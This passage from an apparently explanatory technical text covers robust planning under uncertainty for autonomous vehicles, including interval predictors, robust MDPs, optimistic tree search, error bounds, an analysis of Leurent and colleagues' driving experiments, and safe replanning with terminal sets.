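This shortcut does not work for the pessimistic reward, because the box at each step depends on all the actions before it. For example, the sequences "faster, slower, slower, faster" and "slower, faster, faster, slower" bring the car to roughly the same position and speed. But if the first sequence takes the car close to another vehicle early on, the predictor must allow for that driver's reactions, and the box widens. The two plans can then have different pessimistic rewards from that point on, even if they continue with the same actions. Leurent and colleagues therefore call the pessimistic reward non-Markovian, meaning that the current state does not determine it.

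The planner could treat the box as the state, since the predictor computes each box from the previous box and the current action. But a box for sixteen variables has 32 limits, so a table with ten values for each limit would have 10³² entries.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In a *robust* MDP, the planner knows only that these probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. If there are finitely many states, dynamic programming can use the worst probabilities at every step:

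v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [R(s) + γ Σ p(s′)v(s′)]

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for action a in state s. The planner starts with any guess for v and applies the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 44 rounds bring it below 1% of its initial size if γ is 0.9. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) describes the uncertainty in a way that gives the robust calculation the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

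The equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. It is exact if the uncertainty set is *(s, a)-rectangular*, which means any combination of choices from the sets P(s, a) is a possible model. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the method to *s-rectangular* sets, where only the choices for different states must be independent. The worst case is then less severe, because the probabilities for two actions in the same state can depend on each other.

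With an s-rectangular set, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. If exactly one of two actions will fail and the planner does not know which, each action fails under one of the models, but choosing by coin toss succeeds half the time under both. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives algorithms that solve many s-rectangular problems with only a logarithmic factor more computation than ordinary MDPs.

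Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* prove this with a system that moves between places on a map and earns a reward only at its starting place. The probabilities of entering each place must add up to 1, so the transition probabilities at different places depend on each other. The worst model keeps the system away from the start for as long as possible, and the resulting reward shows whether the map has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic hard problem. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

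### Enlarging the set to make it rectangular

The set of driver models at the intersection is not rectangular, but the planner can treat it as rectangular by letting the drivers' habits change from one state to the next. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) calls the smallest rectangular set that contains a given set its *rectangular extension*. The extension contains all the original models, so the minimum value over it cannot be higher than the minimum over the original set. Dynamic programming on the extension therefore gives another conservative lower bound.

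Suppose a driver covers either 10 or 20 metres per step, and the car's plan earns the following rewards, without discounting:

| Driver | Reward after step 1 | Reward after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Slow throughout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Slow, then fast | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If drivers keep their habits, only the first two rows are possible, and the robust value is 1. The rectangular extension allows all four rows and gives 0.7. The surrogate value is 0.5, because it adds the lowest reward after step 1 to the lowest reward after step 2. No driver can produce both rewards, even by changing speed, because the vehicle would have to be at 20 metres after both steps.

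For a fixed plan, the surrogate value is at most the value for changing habits, which is at most the robust value. The planner uses the surrogate value, the lowest of the three, because it can compute that value from the boxes.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that rectangular sets are the only ones that dynamic programming can handle for every reward. Researchers had proposed other sets to be less pessimistic. For several of these, dynamic programming works only if the reward does not depend on the next state, and the worst case is then the same as for the rectangular extension. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes newer algorithms that improve a policy gradually instead of using the dynamic programming equation. Some can find a policy's exact worst case, but this takes significant computation.

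### Optimistic planning step by step

For continuous ranges of parameters, Leurent and colleagues' 2019 method evaluates candidate policies and improves them by general-purpose search. Their 2020 method instead searches a tree of action sequences, using an algorithm from *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems* (Hren and Munos, 2008). That algorithm works for any problem in which the actions determine the rewards. The pessimistic rewards meet this condition even though traffic is unpredictable, because the predictor always computes the same boxes for the same actions.

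The root of the tree is the current situation. Every other node stands for a sequence of actions, and a *leaf* is a node whose continuations the planner has not yet computed. For a leaf with d actions, the planner knows d pessimistic rewards, counted from the first state that the plan can affect. Their discounted sum is the leaf's *lower value*:

L = R̲₀ + γR̲₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹R̲_(d−1)

This is the total if every later reward is 0. If every later reward is 1, the total is the *upper value*:

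U = L + γᵈ/(1 − γ)

The surrogate value of every plan that begins with this sequence lies between L and U. (The 2020 paper prints the formula for U without the factors γⁿ in front of the rewards, so an implementation has to restore them.)

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the root as the only leaf.
2. Expand the leaf with the highest upper value by computing the next box and pessimistic reward for each possible action.
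3. Repeat until the time or the budget of expansions runs out.
4. Return the first action of the sequence with the highest lower value.

*A review of optimistic planning in Markov decision processes* explains that, in practice, planners using such algorithms apply the first action and then plan again from the new state.

Suppose that "faster" brings the car to full speed at once, with a reward of 1, and the other two commands give 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the upper values after the first expansion are 10 for "faster" and 9.5 for each of the others. The planner expands "faster" and finds that the next box contains a collision whatever the car does next, so it deletes all three continuations. It then expands "constant speed", which leaves these leaves:

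| Sequence | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Constant speed, faster | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Constant speed, constant speed | 0.95 | 9.05 |
| Constant speed, slower | 0.95 | 9.05 |

If the search stopped here, it would return "constant speed". Otherwise it would expand one of the two leaves with an upper value of 9.5.

Deleting leaves in this way applies the collision test during the search, whereas the published algorithm only gives such boxes a reward of 0. Deletion saves a lot of work because each deleted two-step sequence is the start of 59,049 twelve-step plans.

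The upper value can also be written as

U = 1/(1 − γ) − [(1 − R̲₀) + γ(1 − R̲₁) + … + γᵈ⁻¹(1 − R̲_(d−1))]

The bracketed term is the reward the sequence has lost so far compared with a perfect run. The search therefore always extends the sequence with the smallest loss, just as a shortest-path planner extends the shortest route found so far.

### Optimistic about actions, pessimistic about the model

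The upper value counts the maximum reward for every step the planner has not yet computed. This does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the upper value only determines where the planner computes next. If it is too high, the planner wastes an expansion. The planner makes its final choice using the lower value, which uses the worst state in every computed box and counts zero reward for later steps.

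Some learning algorithms choose the most favourable model that fits the data and act as if it were true, which encourages them to try actions they know little about. This optimism would be dangerous in systems where failures are unacceptable, so Leurent and colleagues reject it for them. Even the upper value in their search is pessimistic about the model, because it limits only the surrogate value. A plan's true value can be higher than its upper value if the other drivers behave better than the worst case.

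### How fast the search converges

Let V* be the highest surrogate value of any plan, and let d be the length of the longest sequence that the search has expanded. When the search chose that sequence, its upper value was the highest of all leaves. It was therefore at least V*, since the best plan begins with one of the leaves. The lower value of the sequence is γᵈ/(1 − γ) less than its upper value, so

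L ≥ V* − γᵈ/(1 − γ)

Lower values never fall as a sequence gets longer, so the planner can return a plan within γᵈ/(1 − γ) of the best. (If it deletes unsafe leaves, V* is the best value among the remaining plans, and d counts only sequences with at least one remaining continuation.)

The same argument shows that the search never expands a sequence of length d unless its best continuation is within γᵈ/(1 − γ) of V*. Suppose the number of such near-optimal sequences grows in proportion to κᵈ. The branching value κ lies between 1 and the number of actions. After K expansions, the search has reached a depth of about log K/log κ, so its remaining error is

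O(K^(−log(1/γ)/log κ))

For γ = 0.9 and κ = 1.5, the exponent is −0.105/0.405 = −0.26. Halving the error then takes about 14 times as many expansions. The following table also shows how many expansions guarantee an error below 1, out of a maximum value of 10, if there are exactly κᵈ near-optimal sequences of each length d:

| κ | Exponent | Extra work to halve the error | Expansions for an error below 1 |
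|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −1.11 | 1.9 times | 72 |
| 1.5 | −0.26 | 14 times | about 15,000 |
| 3 | −0.096 | about 1,400 times | 15.7 billion |

With three actions and κ = 3, the search may have to expand almost the whole tree. If κ = 1, the error falls exponentially with the number of expansions.

Leurent and colleagues used a budget of 100 expansions. For κ = 1.5, this guarantees only that the plan is within 3.9 of the best surrogate value. The search often does better. For example, if the car can safely stay at full speed, the action sequence that keeps it there never loses reward, and every expansion extends that sequence by one step.

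The rate does not account for the limited choice of actions. If a car has only three possible commands, the search may miss a better plan that needs finer speed control, however long it runs.

### Planning over finitely many models

When the uncertainty set is a finite list, such as the possible routes of the other vehicles, the planner does not need boxes. Each node of the tree stores one predicted state for every model. To expand a node, the planner simulates every action under every model. The lower value of a sequence is then

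L = min over m of [R₀ᵐ + γR₁ᵐ + … + γᵈ⁻¹R_(d−1)ᵐ]

where Rₙᵐ is the reward at step n under model m. The upper value is again L + γᵈ/(1 − γ), and the rest of the search stays the same.

Leurent and colleagues prove the same convergence rate for this version, but each expansion takes more computation. If each of three vehicles can turn left, turn right or go straight, there are 27 combinations of routes, and expanding a node with three actions takes 81 simulations. The planner can reduce this number by dropping routes that contradict what it has observed.

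A finite list of models is usually not rectangular, because a vehicle that turns left under one model keeps turning left in every state. This rules out planners that predict one state at a time and rely on the dynamic programming equation. Leurent and colleagues give Monte Carlo tree search as an example. Their own search avoids the problem by comparing whole sequences.

#### Why the minimum has to come last

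The earlier example of passing an obstacle on the left or right showed that solving each model separately can overestimate the robust value. It can also make the planner choose a bad first action. Suppose another vehicle will reach the intersection either late or early, and the car's plans have these values:

| Plan | Vehicle arrives late | Vehicle arrives early | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, then speed up | 9 | 2 | 2 |
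| Enter, then slow down | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The car should wait, because entering and then either speeding up or slowing down guarantees only 2. The tree search finds this because it compares whole sequences by their minimum value. A planner that solves each model separately would prefer entering, which it values at 9 if the vehicle arrives late and 8 if it arrives early, for a minimum of 8. But to get those values, the car would have to speed up in one case and slow down in the other.

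The value of 8 would be correct if the car could see, right after entering, when the other vehicle will arrive. A fixed sequence of actions can't use this information, so its guaranteed value may be much lower than that of a policy that reacts. An example from the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows how large the difference can be. Every second step, the planner chooses between the same two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the planner doesn't know which. With γ = 0.9, choosing correctly every time earns 4.74. No fixed sequence can guarantee more than half of that, 2.37, because every correct choice under one model is a mistake under the other. A policy that tries one action and switches if it fails earns at least 3.84.

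*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies policies that react in this way, including policies for planners that see only part of the state. One model from a finite list applies throughout, and each observation can rule out some of the other models. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) also keeps the worst-case model fixed from the start, and searches for policies with limited memory.

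### Why only the finite version finds the exact robust value

With a finite list of models, the lower value of a sequence contains the exact worst-case total for the steps computed so far. The only error comes from steps the planner has not yet computed, and it is at most γᵈ/(1 − γ). This error shrinks to zero as the search gets deeper, so the search converges to the highest robust value of any action sequence.

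The interval version also converges, but only to the highest surrogate value. A longer search can't remove the gap between the surrogate and robust values, because the gap comes from the boxes and from taking the minimum at each step.

The planner can combine the two versions if there are finitely many routes and the drivers' habits vary continuously. It predicts a separate series of boxes for each route, adds up the pessimistic rewards along each series, and takes the minimum of these totals. It then loses accuracy only through the uncertainty about habits within each route.

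A planner could reduce this loss further by dividing the parameter range into smaller cells and treating each cell as a model with its own boxes. The result would still be a lower bound, since the cells cover the whole range. But even halving the range of each of the fifteen driver parameters would create 32,768 cells, and the planner would have to predict boxes for all of them at every expansion.

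## What the caution costs in performance

With enough computation, the search finds a plan whose surrogate value is close to the highest possible. That plan may still perform worse on the real system than the best plan would, because the surrogate underestimates some plans more than others. Leurent and colleagues derived an upper bound on this loss in 2020 and measured the loss in simulations in 2019 and 2020.

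### The suboptimality bound

Let a* be the plan with the highest true value, and a_K the plan that the search returns after K expansions. According to the 2020 theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(a*) − V̂ʳ(a_K) ≤ Δ_ω + O(β²/λ_min(G)) + O(K^(−log(1/γ)/log κ))

The constant Δ_ω accounts for disturbances. The term with β, the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, accounts for errors in the estimated parameters, and the term with K is the search error. The true value of plan a_K is at least its surrogate value, so the same sum also bounds the true loss, V(a*) − V(a_K).

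To derive the bound, split the left-hand side:

V(a*) − V̂ʳ(a_K) = [V(a*) − V̂ʳ(a*)] + [V̂ʳ(a*) − V̂ʳ(a_K)]

The second bracket is at most the search error, since no plan's surrogate value exceeds the highest one. The first bracket is the amount by which the surrogate underrates the best plan. At every step, the real state and the state with the lowest reward lie in the same box. Leurent and colleagues assume that the reward is *Lipschitz*, meaning that two states at distance r from each other differ in reward by at most Lr for some constant L. If wₙ is the length of the box's diagonal at step n, then

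V(a*) − V̂ʳ(a*) ≤ L(w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …)

This covers all three sources of slack together, because they all disappear when the boxes shrink to points.

The rest of the proof limits the size of the boxes. Subtracting the predictor's two equations gives the rate at which the side lengths w of the box change:

dw/dt = A₀w + |ΔA|s + |D|(ω̄ − ω̲)

Here |ΔA| is the uncertainty about the matrix, and s = x̄⁺ + x̲⁻ describes how large the states in the box can be. Uncertain parameters and disturbances widen the box. The theorem also has a stability condition, which ensures that A₀ narrows the box strongly enough to keep its size limited. (Neither condition holds in the obstacle task below, where the reward jumps at a collision and nothing pulls the machine's position back.)

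More computation reduces the search error, and more data reduces the estimation error if the motion keeps revealing every parameter. Neither reduces Δ_ω, because past disturbances don't determine the next one. In the earlier example with one state variable, a push of up to 0.1 in either direction can hold the state anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, even if the planner knows the friction is exactly 0.5. With L = 1 and γ = 0.9, the disturbance constant can reach 0.4 × 10 = 4, while the highest possible value is 10. The search error can add as much as 3.9 for 100 expansions and κ = 1.5. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the loss depends on data and computation than for predicting its size.

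### The estimation error falls more slowly than stated

The published proof wrongly assumes that s is at most twice the width of the box, which affects the estimation term. The assumption is true if the box contains zero, but not if the box is narrow and far from zero. For example, for a state between 1.00 and 1.01, s is 1.01 and the width is 0.01.

Because of this mistake, the proof's limit on the width is a multiple of the disturbance range, so the width would be zero without disturbances, even if the friction were unknown. A simple case without disturbances contradicts this. Suppose a state starts at 1 and follows dx/dt = −θx. If θ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the state after one second lies between 0.333 and 0.407, a range of 0.074. If θ lies between 0.99 and 1.01, the range is 0.0074. Reducing the parameter error tenfold reduces the width tenfold, not a hundredfold.

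The estimation term should be of order β/√λ_min(G), not its square. The appendix gives this order when it states its result on the box width, but the proof of that result ends with the square, which then appears in the theorem. If every measurement is informative, the estimation error therefore falls roughly as √(log N/N), the same rate as the width of the ellipsoid, instead of log N/N. It still goes to zero in the long run, provided the states stay bounded.

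### The roundabout experiments of 2019

In their 2019 paper, Leurent and colleagues simulated a car entering a roundabout with flowing traffic. The car was rewarded for driving fast along its route without colliding, and could speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. In one experiment, the planner was given the other drivers' habits but not their routes, so it listed every exit they might take and used the tree search for finitely many models. In the other, it was given their routes but only the range of their habits, so it used predicted intervals and a general policy search.

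Leurent and colleagues compared each robust planner with a nominal planner and with an *oracle*, which had the exact model. They ran 100 episodes for each.

| Unknown to the planner | Planner | Lowest return | Mean return ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Oracle | 9.83 | 10.84 ± 0.16 |
| Routes | Nominal | 2.09 | 8.85 ± 3.53 |
| Routes | Robust | 8.99 | 10.78 ± 0.34 |
| Driving habits | Nominal | 1.99 | 9.95 ± 2.38 |
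| Driving habits | Robust | 7.88 | 10.73 ± 0.61 |

The robust planners' mean returns were at most about 1% below the oracle's. These differences are less than twice their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The gap is clearer in the lowest returns, where the robust planner fell 0.84 short of the oracle with unknown routes and 1.95 short with unknown habits.

Caution raised the average return above the nominal planner's, but the nominal planner was a fairly weak baseline because it picked its model at random from the uncertainty set, while a real system would use its best estimate. The lowest returns are the worst results in 100 random episodes, so the robust value may be lower.

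### The obstacle and intersection experiments of 2020

The 2020 experiments used a stronger baseline. In the obstacle task, the machine with unknown friction had to reach a goal. Its reward was 0 during a collision and 1/(1 + distance to the goal) otherwise. Both planners estimated the friction as the machine moved, but the nominal planner used only the estimate, while the robust planner used the confidence set around it.

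At the intersection, Leurent and colleagues tested two nominal planners. One was given every driver's route, and the other assumed the routes that best fitted the observed motion. The robust planner wasn't given the routes and accounted for every possible one.

Both tasks also included a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. It trained for 3,000 episodes before the test. Each planner then ran one episode on each of 100 random seeds.

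| Task | Planner | Runs with a collision | Lowest return | Mean return ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Oracle | 0% | 11.6 | 14.2 ± 1.3 |
| Obstacles | Nominal | 4% | 2.8 | 13.8 ± 2.0 |
| Obstacles | Robust | 0% | 10.4 | 13.0 ± 1.5 |
| Obstacles | DQN | 6% | 1.7 | 12.3 ± 2.5 |
| Intersection | Oracle | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 ± 0.5 |
| Intersection | Nominal, known routes | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 ± 1.5 |
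| Intersection | Nominal, guessed routes | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 ± 0.3 |
| Intersection | Robust | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 ± 0.3 |
| Intersection | DQN | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 ± 0.6 |

In the obstacle task, the robust planner's mean return was 6% below the nominal planner's. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. It shrank during an episode as the planner learned the friction and its confidence set became smaller.

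The nominal planner's four collisions have little effect on its average return. Even if all four had reduced the return to 2.8, they would have lowered the mean by less than 0.5. A designer who compared only average returns would choose the nominal planner even though it sometimes crashes.

In Leurent and colleagues' intersection experiment, the robust planner performed worse on average than a nominal planner that knew the routes, which the robust planner did not know. It did better than the nominal planner that had to guess the routes, with no collisions instead of 33 and a mean return of 7.1 instead of 6.4. The paper's statement that the robust planner performed worse than the nominal agent on average is therefore true only of the first comparison.

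The standard deviation of 0.3 for the planner that guessed the routes looks wrong. Its worst run was 2.9 below the mean, which alone would account for nearly all of the variance, so the other 99 returns would have to be almost identical, even though a third of the runs ended in a collision. The paper may have swapped the standard deviations of the two nominal planners.

During training, the DQN collided 897 times on average in the obstacle task (30% of episodes) and 1,058 times at the intersection (35%). The robust planner learned its parameters during the test episode, but it started with the form of the equations of motion, while the network had to learn everything from experience. The comparison therefore shows how much prior knowledge can help, but it doesn't show that robust planning learns better from the same information.

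### What a hundred runs can show

A conference reviewer of the 2020 paper by Leurent and colleagues wrote that the experiments "clearly demonstrate the superiority" of the method. The strength of the evidence on collisions depends on which comparison is used.

A planner that collides with probability p in each run completes 100 runs without a collision with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 37% for p = 1% and 5% for p = 3%. Zero collisions in 100 runs therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the collision rate is below about 3%. Supporting a rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a collision.

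The difference between four collisions and none is not decisive either. If both planners were equally safe and four of the 200 runs ended in collisions, all four would fall to the nominal planner with probability

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97)/(200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 6%

Counting the opposite result as well gives a probability of 12%, above the usual 5% threshold. For 33 collisions against none, it is less than one in a billion.

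The evidence is stronger when the two tasks are combined. The nominal planner with an estimated model and the nominal planner that knew the routes each collided in four of 100 runs, while the robust planner never collided. If the planners were equally safe, there would be a less than 1% chance that all eight collisions involved the nominal planners.

These calculations show how often collisions would happen in the same simulations, but not in real traffic, where drivers may behave in ways the uncertainty set excludes.

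### The setting δ = 0.9

The value of 0.9 that the 2020 paper lists for δ probably means 90% confidence, not the 10% that it implies when read literally.

The simulator's code supports this reading. In a copy of that code on GitHub, the file *utils.py* sets δ to 0.1 by default. A comment calls δ the "confidence level", but the code uses it as the probability of failure, as the theorem does. Leurent's thesis also calls δ a "confidence level" but defines the confidence as 1 − δ. The function that builds the parameter box always uses the default, so the intended confidence is 90%. The published experiments may have used a different value.

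The choice of δ has little effect on the size of the set. In the friction example with 100 measurements, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers β from 5.13 to 4.48, which makes the ellipsoid only 13% narrower.

Two other details of the code affect the box's width more. The code uses √β where the proof requires β, which makes the box less than half the correct width. But its default noise variance is 0.1, ten times the value in the paper's appendix, which widens the box by a factor of about 3.2. With the code's other defaults, and with measurement noise as the only error, the box after 100 measurements at 1 metre per second is about 1.4 times as wide as the correct formula requires. The larger variance happens to more than offset the use of √β in this example, but with a larger β or more noise the box could be too small.

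Even 90% confidence is low for road traffic. Cheng, Murray and Burdick argue that safety guarantees for robots among people require δ below 10⁻⁸, while almost all existing work uses 0.001 or more. They also argue, using recorded human driving and synthetic data, that current learning methods cannot calculate accurate bounds for such rare events.

In the friction example, reducing δ from 0.1 to 10⁻⁸ widens the ellipsoid by only 60%. But this calculation assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which limits how often extreme errors occur. Checking that assumption for events with a probability of one in a hundred million would require an enormous dataset.

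### When every plan might end in a collision

The experiments measured a modest loss, but caution can also stop a car altogether. Leurent gives the example of overtaking a vehicle whose driver might change lanes at the last moment. A planner that always considers this possibility never overtakes, and similar reasoning can keep it from merging or crossing an intersection. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

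Suppose a car is trying to merge between two vehicles whose centres are 40 metres apart. The planner's model specifies only that each vehicle drives at a constant speed between 8 and 12 metres per second. In the worst case, the front vehicle is slow and the rear one fast, so the distance between their centres after t seconds is 40 − 4t metres. If all three vehicles are 5 metres long, the car fits only while this distance is at least 10 metres, which is for the first 7.5 seconds. A planner that plans twelve seconds ahead therefore rejects the gap, even if both vehicles actually keep the same speed.

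If the same happens with every gap, and another vehicle might hit the car if it waits, every plan fails the collision test. The surrogate value does not rank the plans sensibly either. Suppose a car earns 0.5 per step until a collision ends all reward. A plan that might collide at step 5, but only with a very unusual driver, has a surrogate value of 2.05. A plan that collides with almost any driver at step 6 scores 2.34. The planner prefers the second plan because the surrogate value accounts for when a collision is possible but not how likely it is.

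The robust planner's mean return at the simulated intersection was 4% below the oracle's, and the planner did not freeze. Its uncertainty set contained only drivers who followed known rules and whose habits varied within limited ranges. A larger set or denser traffic could have left it with no safe plan.

#### Reducing the uncertainty

The most direct remedy is a smaller uncertainty set. If the set in the merging example limits both speeds to between 9 and 11 metres per second, the gap stays large enough for 15 seconds, and the merge passes the test. The planner can narrow the range by observing the drivers for longer. Leurent also developed a neural network that improves predictions by accounting for interactions between vehicles. A designer can also exclude unusual behaviour from the set, but then the guarantee doesn't cover it.

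More accurate prediction methods have a similar effect. If a planner overestimated the range of speeds in the merging example by a factor of 1.37, the average ratio of predicted to simulated ranges for Shen and Chou's quadrotors, the gap would seem to close after 5.5 seconds instead of 7.5. With the ratio for their robot arm, 1.75, it would seem to close after 4.3 seconds. These ratios measure how much room the planner gives up, but not how much reward it loses.

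#### Modelling interaction

Many self-driving systems first predict how other vehicles will move and then plan a path around them. Leurent and colleagues, citing work by Trautman and Krause from 2010, argue that this approach makes the car too cautious because it ignores how other drivers react to the car. A driver on a main road usually brakes when a car merges in front of them, but a prediction made before the car chooses its plan cannot include that reaction.

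The planners of Leurent and colleagues make a separate prediction for each plan. In the merging example, the prediction can then include the rear vehicle slowing down after the car pulls in, instead of continuing at 12 metres per second. If even the least attentive driver in the set brakes soon enough, the planner can accept the gap. The guarantee then depends on how hard drivers really brake.

#### Accepting a measured risk

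A designer can also replace the worst case with a less severe measure. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst outcome.

In the earlier example, crossing the intersection at full speed earns 10, or 2.71 in the 1% of runs that end in a crash. If waiting first always earns 8.645, the choice depends on α:

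| Criterion | Value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.93 | Cross |
| CVaR at 10% | 9.27 | Cross |
| CVaR at 5% | 8.54 | Wait |
| Worst case | 2.71 | Wait |

CVaR is also a worst case, taken over probabilities. It equals the lowest average that an adversary could produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise the crash probability from 1% to 20%, which lowers the average to 0.2 × 2.71 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.54. The designer can therefore adjust the caution continuously by changing α.

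This flexibility has two drawbacks. The planner needs probabilities for the other drivers' behaviour, which the worst-case method does not need, and a plan with a favourable CVaR can still end in a collision. At α = 10%, the car crosses and crashes in one run out of a hundred. The related *value at risk*, the threshold that separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest, may not reflect the crash at all. At 10% it is 10 in this example, the same as for a plan that never crashes.

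Leurent proposes separating progress from safety. The planner maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the probability of a collision, within a set budget. Leurent trains a range of driving policies, from cautious to aggressive, so that a designer can change the accepted risk while the car is driving. In the example, a budget of 0.5% rules out always crossing at full speed, but a policy that crosses in half of all cases and waits in the rest meets it exactly. The budget limits the average number of collisions over many runs, so it does not guarantee that any particular crossing is safe.

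## Keeping the guarantee while replanning

All the guarantees so far apply to a single plan that the car executes from start to finish. In practice, a planner executes only the first action of each plan, then replans using the latest measurements. Even if every plan is safe up to its horizon, the car can still reach a state from which no safe plan exists.

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a wall 25 metres away. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Its planner looks one second ahead and replans every second. Holding its speed passes the collision test, because the car will still be 15 metres from the wall a second later. At 15 metres, the same plan passes again. At 5 metres, every plan fails, since even full braking takes the car into the wall.

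A longer horizon makes such traps rarer but does not remove them. In the earlier merging example, the gap could close after 7.5 seconds, so a planner that looked only five seconds ahead would accept it.

The tree-search planner in Leurent's thesis replans at every step but sets no condition on where the plan ends, so it can lose the guarantee. The theorem covers the whole sequence of actions that the planner checked, but the car never executes the whole sequence. The absence of collisions in the 2020 experiments therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

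### Ending every plan in a safe set

The usual remedy is to accept a plan only if it ends in a *terminal safe set*, a set of collision-free states with a known controller that keeps the system inside the set forever, for every model and disturbance in the uncertainty set. Control engineers call such a set robustly invariant.

In the wall example, one such set contains every state in which the car is at least its stopping distance from the wall, and the controller applies full braking. At 15 metres, the planner now rejects staying at full speed because that plan leaves the car 5 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 10 metres. It accepts a plan that brakes at once, which leaves the car 7.5 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 2.5 metres.

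In traffic, a simple choice is to stop somewhere no other vehicle can reach, such as behind the stop line of an intersection. Stopping in a motorway lane qualifies only if every driver in the uncertainty set would brake or swerve in time.

The planner then works as follows:

1. Start with a plan whose boxes contain no collision and whose last box lies in the terminal safe set.
2. Execute the first action and measure the new state.
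3. Search for a new plan that passes the same two tests.
4. If the search succeeds in time, switch to the new plan. Otherwise continue with the old one, and hand over to the terminal controller when it ends.

The fallback also protects the car when the planner runs out of time. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes several options in that case, including the latest intermediate solution that passed the safety check and a separate trajectory that stops the car.

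A fallback can make some exploration safe. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) starts from a cautious backup trajectory and generates alternatives that leave it temporarily to gather information. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) builds a backup that remains valid for the rest of the horizon, however long the planner chooses to explore. This could help a machine learn parameters that it cannot learn by watching, as long as the backup is valid for every parameter value not yet ruled out.

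### Why a safe plan always remains

A planner is *recursively feasible* if having a safe plan now guarantees that it will have one at every later replanning step. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one.

Let B(k, n) be the box for step k that the planner predicts at step n. Suppose the plan at step n has N actions and passes both tests. After the first action, N − 1 actions remain, and the planner adds one step of the terminal controller to the end. This *shifted plan* is safe if the new boxes lie inside the old ones:

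B(k, n + 1) ⊆ B(k, n) for k = n + 1, …, n + N

The old boxes contained no collision, so the new ones contain none either. The box at step n + N still lies in the terminal safe set, and the terminal controller keeps the system there for the extra step. The shifted plan therefore passes both tests, and the same argument applies at every later step.

The new boxes lie inside the old ones if four conditions hold.

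- The new parameter set must lie inside the old one. The planner therefore has to intersect its confidence sets over time, as Leurent notes in the proof.
- The new starting box must lie inside the old prediction for that moment. Suppose the old box runs from 0 to 1 and a sensor with an error of up to 0.1 reads 0.95. The measurement alone gives 0.85 to 1.05, so the planner must cut this interval off at 1.
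- The disturbance limits must not widen.
- The predictor must give smaller boxes when its inputs shrink.

*Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) meets the first condition with set-membership estimation. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) proves recursive feasibility by showing that the predicted region around the shifted plan lies inside the region around the old plan.

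If one of these conditions fails, the planner may reject the shifted plan, but the plan is still safe. The old prediction already covered it, and that prediction remains correct if the real parameters were in the old set and the disturbances stay within their old limits. The planner can also intersect each new box with the old box for the same moment. If both predictions are correct, the real state lies in both boxes and therefore in their intersection.

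A similar rule preserves the minimum reward. Let Lₙ be the lower value of the plan in force at step n, and suppose the planner switches only to plans whose lower value is at least that of the rest of the old plan. The reward Rₙ that the car actually earns is never below the pessimistic reward, so

Rₙ + γLₙ₊₁ ≥ Lₙ

Applying this at every step shows that the car earns at least L₀ in total, even if it never completes any of its plans.

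### The interval-based predictive controller

Engineers call repeated planning over a finite horizon *model predictive control* (MPC). In 2020 Leurent and colleagues combined MPC with their interval predictor in a controller that has a terminal safe set.

At each replanning step, the controller updates the parameter set and searches for the control signal with the lowest quadratic cost, which penalises wide or distant bounds and strong control. Both predicted bounds must satisfy the state constraints at every moment up to the horizon T, including between time steps, and must lie in the terminal set at time T. The controller applies the signal for a short time and then replans.

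The terminal set contains pairs of lower and upper bounds, not single states. This matters because a predicted box can grow beyond a safe set even when every real trajectory stays inside. The terminal controller is a feedback law that uses both bounds and can react differently to their positive and negative parts:

u = K₀ξ + K₁ξ⁺ + K₂ξ⁻ + Sδ

Here ξ contains the two bounds, ξ⁺ and ξ⁻ are their positive and negative parts, and δ contains the known disturbance limits. The designer computes the matrices K₀, K₁ and K₂ in advance by solving linear matrix inequalities, and computes S separately. Once the bounds enter the terminal set, the controller stops optimising and uses only this feedback.

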